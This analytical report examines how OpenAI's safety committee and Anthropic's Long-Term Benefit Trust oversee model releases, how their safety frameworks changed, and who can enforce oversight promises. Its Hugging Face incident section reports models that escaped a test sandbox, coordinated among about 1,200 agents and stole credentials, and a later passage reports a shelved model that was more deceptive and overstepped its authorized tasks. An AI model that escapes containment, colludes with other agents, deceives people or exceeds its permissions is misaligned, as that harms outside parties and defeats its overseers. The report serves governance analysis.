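The committee's powers became harder to take away in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI had first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments OpenAI made in that state. OpenAI also signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that contains nearly the same commitments.

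The agreements require the directors of the business to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If delaying a model would cost OpenAI a billion dollars in sales, the directors must ignore that loss when they decide whether the model is safe enough.

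A director could still sincerely believe that releasing a model serves the mission, because people would benefit from having it sooner or because OpenAI has to stay ahead of less careful rivals. The rule's scope is also unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal advocates who opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue. Executives who treat a launch date as a commercial matter might never apply the rule to it.

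In the California memorandum, OpenAI also promises a contract between the nonprofit and the business that gives the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice". OpenAI has to send the attorney general the contract and any important amendments, but as of September 2026 it had not published the terms. Because the right is tied to current practice, the contract preserves a real right of approval if launches already waited for the committee's consent, but otherwise it may preserve only a right to object.

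Kolter's own descriptions leave it unclear whether the committee can stop a release. He told the Associated Press that it could "request delays" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*), which sounds weaker than the power to block a launch. But when he testified six months later, he mentioned the committee's "final review" of a model, which suggests that OpenAI does wait for that review before launching.

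The committee can require OpenAI to add safeguards or stop a launch "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", in Delaware's wording. Management therefore cannot overcome an objection by showing that it followed its own framework. The nonprofit must also give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the business's board. He can attend all of the business board's meetings as an observer, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. This access partly fixes a problem from 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI's directors relied on Altman to tell them which features a safety board had approved. It does not help if executives do not inform either board.

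The three other members of Kolter's committee also sat on the board of the business. The agreements require them to consider only the mission when they act on the committee, but they also help run a company that needs revenue. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the committee needed more independence, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

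Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Before the agreements, however, OpenAI could have changed those powers without telling anyone. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original plan.

### Two sets of safety rules

The committee oversees a process that managers run under the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders decide. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so the framework did not reflect the powers in the restructuring agreements.

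The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High threshold, at which a model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it also needs them during development. A model would reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, for example, if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and the framework required the company to "halt further development" of any such model until it had.

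The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 differs from these rules in several ways.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
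| Models covered | Models in development, in internal use and on release | Models released outside OpenAI, and some internal use |
| If the risk is too high | No release, and for Critical models no further development, until safeguards exist | No release until safeguards reduce the risk |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. That is a fair description of its rules on internal use and on halting development. But the newer framework also covers much smaller disasters and includes dangers that the older one does not track.

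The legal difference between the frameworks is more worrying. OpenAI designated the newer one as its official framework under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, so the state can fine the company for violating it. The promises found only in the older Preparedness Framework, including the rules on internal testing, carry no such penalty. OpenAI responds that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and goes beyond what the law requires.

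### The delays Kolter described

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, according to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He said its questions or requests for more data before the final review had ended up delaying a model "many other times", and that there had been no pushback.

Kolter's testimony is the best available evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. He was under oath, and one would expect informal delays if managers have to satisfy the committee before launching. But he was describing the work of a committee he leads, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long, or why. In November 2025 he had refused to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The public learned about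 the delays only because Elon Musk sued OpenAI over a different matter.

The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays that mattered little to them. A delay that executives strongly opposed, such as one that let a competitor launch first, would be a better test, but Kolter's testimony does not describe one.

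### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Fortune (2026) reported that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

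According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) had found a way to communicate with each other. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. Agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face published its own report of the attack.

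OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to stop the tests:

- May 12: Agents began exchanging messages on an internal system. A team noticed this during May but did not understand its significance.
- June 27: Staff linked suspicious activity to the cyber tests, but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- July 4: Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then repaired.
- July 7: OpenAI resumed the cyber tests.

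The company had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests.

None of these decisions was about a release, so the committee's power to halt one did not apply, but its other powers may have. The California memorandum gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment" and a right of approval over OpenAI's actions on safety and security. Read broadly, these powers could have required OpenAI to get the committee's approval before resuming the tests on July 7. But the committee could not have objected to something it had not heard about, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

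A part-time committee cannot approve every test. It also needs OpenAI to run dangerous tests, since they provide much of the evidence for deciding whether a model is safe to release. To catch a problem like this one, the committee would have to rely on rules for when staff must stop a test and report to the directors.

OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. But it had deliberately reduced the safeguards for these tests and may need to do so again. It has since isolated its tests more strictly. For its next model, Astra, OpenAI also monitored all of the model's reasoning and introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before anyone in the company uses it.

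The outside research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior and published their findings in August, on the same day as OpenAI's technical report, so outsiders know far more about this failure than about either of the committee's formal delays.

### Clearing Astra

Astra tested the strictest rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had Critical cyber abilities, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

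OpenAI gave some evidence for this judgment. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

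These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, the model still failed to refuse about one jailbreak attempt in twelve, so blocking those attempts depended on OpenAI's other filters.

Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising. Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but it had still not added any to the framework when it announced that Astra was nearly ready. OpenAI had promised in August to update the framework, and had slowed its training in the meantime. OpenAI could also argue that it had worked out the safeguards in practice before restarting the largest run.

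That is a reasonable defense of the restart, but not of everything before it. After a two-week pause in some of its training, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, which a literal reading of "halt further development" did not allow. The company might reply that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI wrote in its newer framework that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, and from August 7 it could not rule this out for Astra.

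An independent committee could settle this kind of dispute, but *Path to Astra* does not mention the SSC. Under the restructuring agreements, the committee should have had a chance to withhold its approval. It may have approved the release after a thorough review, or attached conditions that OpenAI did not publish.

### The model OpenAI shelved

A few weeks later, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 28, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

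Management probably made this decision. Jain, who is part of management, explained it by citing the company's own tests and standards, not an order from the committee. The committee could still have influenced the decision, because executives have little reason to submit a model they expect it to refuse. But executives also had other reasons for caution so soon after the Hugging Face incident, including the risk of another public failure.

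On the same day, OpenAI published guidelines for checking models earlier in development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. If OpenAI also sends these documents to the committee, the committee could raise concerns months before a launch, when a delay would be less disruptive. The company was still turning the guidelines into a formal framework.

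### Directors, staff and reports

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain published a review of how well OpenAI had kept its promises to the attorneys general. Five advocates, rather than neutral auditors, wrote it: Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI. OpenAI had served Calvin with a subpoena at his home while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit.

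The paper assessed 20 commitments. It judged that OpenAI had kept five and partly kept one, and presumed eight more kept because it found no sign of a breach. It classed three as potentially broken and one as uncertain, and two were not yet due. It found no definite breach, but it had little evidence either way for many of the commitments.

One of the three potential breaches concerns the rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety issues. The case for this breach relies mainly on the Hugging Face incident, which is weak evidence. An avoidable accident shows that someone made bad decisions, but not that the directors considered shareholders' profits.

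Their criticism of the committee's resources is stronger. They found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business, even though the business must give it the staff and other help it reasonably needs, free of charge. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and six months later it still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role.

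The nonprofit could fix this if it wanted to. If the nonprofit and the business disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the California memorandum lets the nonprofit's board decide. The nonprofit also owns a stake in OpenAI worth close to $200 billion, so it could presumably afford to hire its own experts. But at the time of the review, nine of its ten directors also sat on the board of the business.

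For now, the committee appears to depend mostly on OpenAI's employees for technical work, so the future of the company's Preparedness team matters. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The third potential breach is of the promise that most directors of the business will be independent. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. But the authors found that six of the nonprofit's ten directors, all of whom also sat on the board of the business, had commercial ties to the company or its market. D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. These ties do not necessarily break the promise, because the memorandum lets the board of the business decide which relationships compromise a director's judgment.

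OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director, besides Kolter, serving only on the nonprofit's board. It appears to have met that deadline in September, soon after the review, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee. He will attend meetings of the business's board only as a non-voting observer.

California's wording is slightly awkward because it calls for a "current" nonprofit director to fill this role, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum. Delaware's version requires two nonprofit directors who do not serve on the other board. Christiano's appointment meets that requirement and serves the purpose of both agreements.

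Christiano has expertise that a board committee would normally have to get from the company's staff. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He remains a government adviser, but in that role he will recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He wrote that joining the board was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

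If all its earlier members have stayed, the committee now has five members, three of whom also help direct the business. Those three could outvote the other two, Kolter and Christiano.

The business must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. It had not been published by early September, and it is unclear whether it has appeared since. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to explain when the committee had used its powers and how it had learned of the problems before the Hugging Face attack. But the memorandum does not require that much detail, so OpenAI could meet its obligation without mentioning the committee's decisions.

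### Three dismissals in October

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

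The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. They denied leaking information to the press and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and he told reporters that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable, and said that senior leaders and board members knew about this work.

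Wang's case was different. She had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and said the IT department had failed to remove her access when she no longer needed it. She opened a sensitive email, which she said was an accident, and told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders cannot tell which side is right without seeing the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company can reasonably discipline staff who mishandle confidential information, even if they mean well. But the researchers wrote in their letter that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, the staff may not have known exactly what they could share.

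The dismissals could affect the committee whichever account is correct. Its members are part-time, and employees are often the first to notice that a test has gone wrong or that a summary for the board leaves something out. In 2023 OpenAI's directors learned much of what troubled them about Altman from his executives. The three researchers worried that their former colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns inside the company or with outside safety groups.

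They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR or to restrict outside auditors. Altman had publicly promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In November the company began a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on where the assessors work, how they talk to employees and when they can publish.

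OpenAI therefore did not end its work with METR. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared to offer much more restricted access than Altman had promised.

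## What say does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have over releases?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect four of the company's seven directors but normally has no vote on a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy, and they tell the trust afterwards. They need the trust's consent in only one kind of case, and they largely decide when that case has arisen. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to require an outside review of the company's risk reports.

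### A shareholder with no stake in the profits

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021, then spent two years revising the design with outside lawyers. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company then amended its charter to create a class of shares, Class T, for the trust alone. These shares carry almost no claim on profits, but they give the trust the right to elect and remove some directors. The five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

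*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three of the lawyers behind the design, explains that the Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim instead of particular people. The trustees must make sure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, so they cannot consider only safety. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, have to ignore shareholders' interests when deciding safety questions.

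Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors. Trustees serve one-year terms. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments but do not have to follow their advice.

The trust's share of the board was to grow in stages, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. The board originally had five seats, so a decision needed three votes.

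| Stage | Directors the trust elects | Directors other shareholders elect | Votes the trust's directors need from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, whatever happened. It said it was starting gradually because young companies often work best with few people to satisfy, and because the design was an experiment that might need correcting.

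Even in the third stage, the trust's directors could stop a launch or replace the chief executive only if all three agreed, as in the Tarn example.

The trust also receives advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to their directors, but not a veto.

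### From a risk report to a release

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), based on Wall Street Journal reporting, says the trust can stop company decisions. For most releases, it could do so only indirectly, through the directors it elects. Anthropic never expected the trust to take part in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted the trust to make sure the company's leaders had reasons to test future models carefully instead of rushing to be first.

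The main document in a release decision is the risk report, which covers all of Anthropic's public models and its most dangerous internal ones. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a report every three to six months rather than for every launch. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognizing this.

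Company experts draft the risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The board and the trust receive the report and these criticisms only after the two executives have approved the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves individual deployment decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can require the company to halt a launch.

Suppose Anthropic's executives approve a report on March 1 and send it to the trust on March 3. If the company has also arranged an outside review, the reviewers should have the report by March 10, and Anthropic would ask for their public comments by April 9. A model that Anthropic launched on March 5 would have been available for five weeks by then. The trustees could have called their directors before the launch, but the policy would not have required anyone to wait for them.

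### When the trust has to agree

The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little to the danger from competitors' models. If this argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, both the trust and the board must approve the risk report.

This is a real approval right, and it covers an argument that a company under commercial pressure would find especially tempting. But it applies only if the argument played a "major" role rather than a supporting one, and the policy has the Responsible Scaling Officer interpret such terms. The trust may therefore depend on an executive to recognize that its consent is necessary.

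The right is also easier to remove than the trust's power to elect directors, because it comes from the policy, not the charter. The trustees could advise the board against removing it and later replace directors who voted to do so, but they could not veto the removal.

### What outside reviewers add

The trust can request a public or private review of all or part of a risk report, and Anthropic must arrange one. The reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether Anthropic had good reasons for what it removed from the public version. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish whatever they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

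A full review is required even without a request if the model is "highly capable" and the public report leaves out too much. The trust can declare on its own authority that a report leaves out too much. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress in a way that is likely to speed it up further.

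Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy, as critics attacked the company for racing toward AI that can build itself. If that part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic must now get outside review of any heavily redacted report on the model.

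The policy also provides for an outside check, roughly once a year, on whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not on whether its decisions were right. A company could pass such a check after releasing a dangerous model, as long as it had obtained the required sign-offs in the right order.

All of this is separate from the auditors that six companies have promised to hire by the end of December 2026. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They may see problems much earlier than someone who reads a finished report.

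### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy promised to pause development as well as deployment, and this promise did not depend on any overseer's vote. GovAI explains that the policy tied the promise to a series of capability levels, each with its own required protections. The promise weakened over the following three years.

| Version | When Anthropic had to hold back |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | If the protections for the next level were not ready |
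| 2.0 (October 2024) | If safeguards were inadequate, with more flexible rules for judging this |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | In two situations that depend on what competitors are doing |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, with a statement that Anthropic may also pause at other times |

Version 2.0 kept the basic commitment but replaced many fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the danger thresholds. Anthropic also disclosed that it had broken some of its earlier rules. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but it was assessing its own lapses and relaxing a rule it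 had written itself.

By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had a rule that if a model already needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could immediately provide, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until the full safeguards were ready. This was more flexible than a simple rule to stop, but Anthropic still had to meet a standard that did not depend on its competitors.

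Version 3.0 dropped that standard. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it must wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

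Neither commitment applies in a close race if even one competitor is careless, and that is when a developer is under the most pressure to lower its standards. Anthropic also judges whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

Anthropic's argument has some merit. If three companies are a month apart, one of them can stop for six months without making the other two any safer. An honest limited promise may also be better than an ambitious one the company would break. But the original promise was valuable because it bound Anthropic in circumstances where its executives would want to continue. The company withdrew it before those circumstances arose and left the decision to the same executives.

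Critics saw the same approach when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as a commitment to accept embedded evaluators even if other companies didn't, but to slow the pace of AI only if the rest of the industry did too. He also thought the filing played down the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Techkoll reported that Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, criticized the company's race toward self-improving AI.

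The 2026 revision required board approval and consultation with the trust, but Anthropic's published record of changes does not describe the trustees' advice. Two months later, the trust gained new powers over outside review. The trustees may have asked for these powers in return for supporting the revision, but the timing does not show that they did.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the voluntary pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A pause on general release does not by itself prevent Anthropic from training stronger models,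 using them internally or giving selected customers access.

Amodei called the company's recent steps voluntary and hoped to formalize them over time. When Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, the latest version was still 3.4, from July, so the policy had no new rule about when the pause could end or whether the trust would have to agree.

### Five seats, then seven

The trust was slow to use its main power, which is electing directors. Its predecessor on paper was due to elect one in 2023, but the trust's first choice, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, didn't join the board until 2024. He resigned in May 2026, and loops thought the likely reason was a conflict of interest.

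By October 2026 the board had seven seats. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. The trust had gained the right to elect the other four, a majority, before the 2027 deadline. It had filled three of those seats with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. When announcing Narasimhan's appointment, Anthropic emphasized his experience bringing new medicines to patients in a heavily regulated industry.

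Kreps's old seat was still empty in late October. The trust's directors could have won a vote four to three with all seven seats filled, but the vacancy meant that a split between the two groups would be three to three. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive normally breaks a tie, so Dario Amodei could have decided a dispute about his own plan to release a model, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have prevented this by appointing one more director.

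Of the trust's five original members, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. The other members at that point were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Bernanke joined in July and Stubbs filled one of two vacancies in October, so for a time the trust had only three members.

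One of those vacancies opened when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had joined the trust that January. When Anthropic announced his appointment as a trustee, it stressed that trustees have no financial stake in the company. A trustee who hopes for a job there can still have a reason to avoid upsetting its executives. Nothing suggests that this influenced Cuéllar, but a waiting period before trustees could join the company would remove the doubt.

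### Founders, employees and a designated director

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and by mid-November the listing was close. Kahn had reported a possible valuation of more than $2 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale.

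The founders gain the most from the new arrangement. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the seven founders share a special class of stock. When most of them agree, it carries 50.1% of the shareholder vote, enough to elect three directors. If they cannot form a majority, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders.

The trust keeps its right to elect four directors, but one of them is now a "designated" director. When the trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and let Anthropic's employees vote on it.

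This gives the trust three secure seats and the founders three. If the two groups disagree, the designated director has the deciding vote. If the trustees tried to replace that director to stop a release, the committee could send the question to the employees, many of whom presumably own shares. At OpenAI in 2023, almost all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's founders could overrule the trust with the employees' help, and that the trust would run the company only after enough founders had left.

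Employees might also side with the trust. Many people join Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and at least 200 employees receive each risk report unredacted. They may understand a model's dangers better than most trustees. But a staff vote takes time to organize, so it is unlikely to help with a launch that is days away.

The new structure protects the founders and the trust from outside investors. In *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the Irish Times expected the company to ask investors for patience during its first years on the market while it spent billions of dollars. Shareholders who wanted faster releases could sell their shares, but they could not elect a new board as long as the founders were united.

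### Could shareholders abolish the trust?

Before Anthropic planned its listing, the main criticism of the trust was that investors might be able to abolish it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

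The concern comes from the trust's design. Normally, the trustees must agree to any important change to their powers, together with either the stockholders or, until the trust gained its majority, the directors. But Morley and colleagues also describe a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders make such changes alone, which they present as protection for investors if the trustees misuse their power. The required supermajority grows over time, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as its technology became more dangerous.

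Some override is defensible, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody could otherwise correct a trust that had become incompetent. Whether this one is too easy to use depends on the required percentage, which Anthropic's public descriptions of the trust leave out. If it were 75%, and the founders' 50.1% counted toward it, the listing would protect the trust from outside investors, who could never reach 75% without the founders. The founders could still override the trust with another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the remaining votes.

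loops found no override in the company's charter as it stood in early October 2026. Converting the trust's shares into ordinary ones required the trust's consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Nor was a separate voting agreement, which might limit whom the trust can appoint. loops thought the listing might lead Anthropic to publish both, but argued that the public should not have had to wait for it.

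### What the trustees can find out

The trustees also depend on Anthropic for most of what they know. Their agreement with the company lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their work. Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. These exceptions are fairly narrow, but trustees can only ask about a problem if they have some idea that it exists.

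The Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to brief the trust regularly on training, test results and safeguards. The trustees see the internal criticisms of each risk report along with the final text. But when employees report possible breaches of the policy, the company promises updates only to the board, so the trustees would have to ask for those reports or hear about them from a director.

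The trustees also need to understand what they receive. The first trustees included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's safety committee. The four in office in October 2026 had backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Those backgrounds may be enough for choosing directors, but the trustees would need technical help to judge a marginal-risk argument. They can get that help by requiring an outside review, if they ask before the launch.

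## Who can enforce a promise of independent oversight?

Very few people outside an AI company can sue it for breaking a promise of independent oversight, and state officials hold most of the power to do so. Standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, usually belongs to people who signed an agreement, own shares or hold public office. People whom a dangerous release might harm generally cannot sue until it has harmed them. No court appears to have ordered an AI developer to keep such a promise. The best-known attempt, *Musk v. Altman*, failed in May 2026 because Elon Musk had sued too late.

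### Parties to a contract

Someone who signed a contract has the simplest claim. They have to show that the promise was definite enough to be binding and that the other side broke it. If Hodson's account is right, Google's 2014 agreement with DeepMind about an ethics board was such a contract, but nobody is known to have sued over it.

DeepMind's founders would have found it hard to sue even with a strong case, because they worked for Google and were still waiting for payouts. DeepMind itself may have been a party to the contract, but Google owned DeepMind and could have told it not to sue. Many founders who sell their companies are in this position, because buyers often spread the payment over several years to keep them from leaving.

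The remedies are also a poor fit. Damages compensate claimants for their own losses, and a court could not easily put a monetary value on a founder's loss when an ethics board is denied. An order to set up the board would be more useful, but English judges are reluctant to make orders they would have to keep supervising. English law has let contracts give third parties the right to sue since 1999, so the founders could have given someone else that right, but nobody has reported that they did.

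DeepMind Health's reviewers, who had a pledge instead of a contract, probably had nothing to enforce when Google ended their panel.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is better placed to enforce its power to elect directors because it owns shares. If the company refused to recognize a director the trust had elected, the trustees could ask a Delaware court to decide who sat on the board. Making the trustees do their job is harder. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers behind the design, wrote that Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The public cannot enforce it, and the company and its large investors have the least reason to complain about trustees who are too passive.

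### Shareholders of a benefit corporation

In Delaware, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit with its public purpose. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company. If it is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

At the $2 trillion valuation Kahn mentioned, 2% of Anthropic would be worth $40 billion, which is 20,000 times $2 million. A stock market listing may bring pressure for faster releases, but it would also allow a few wealthy shareholders who care about safety to sue.

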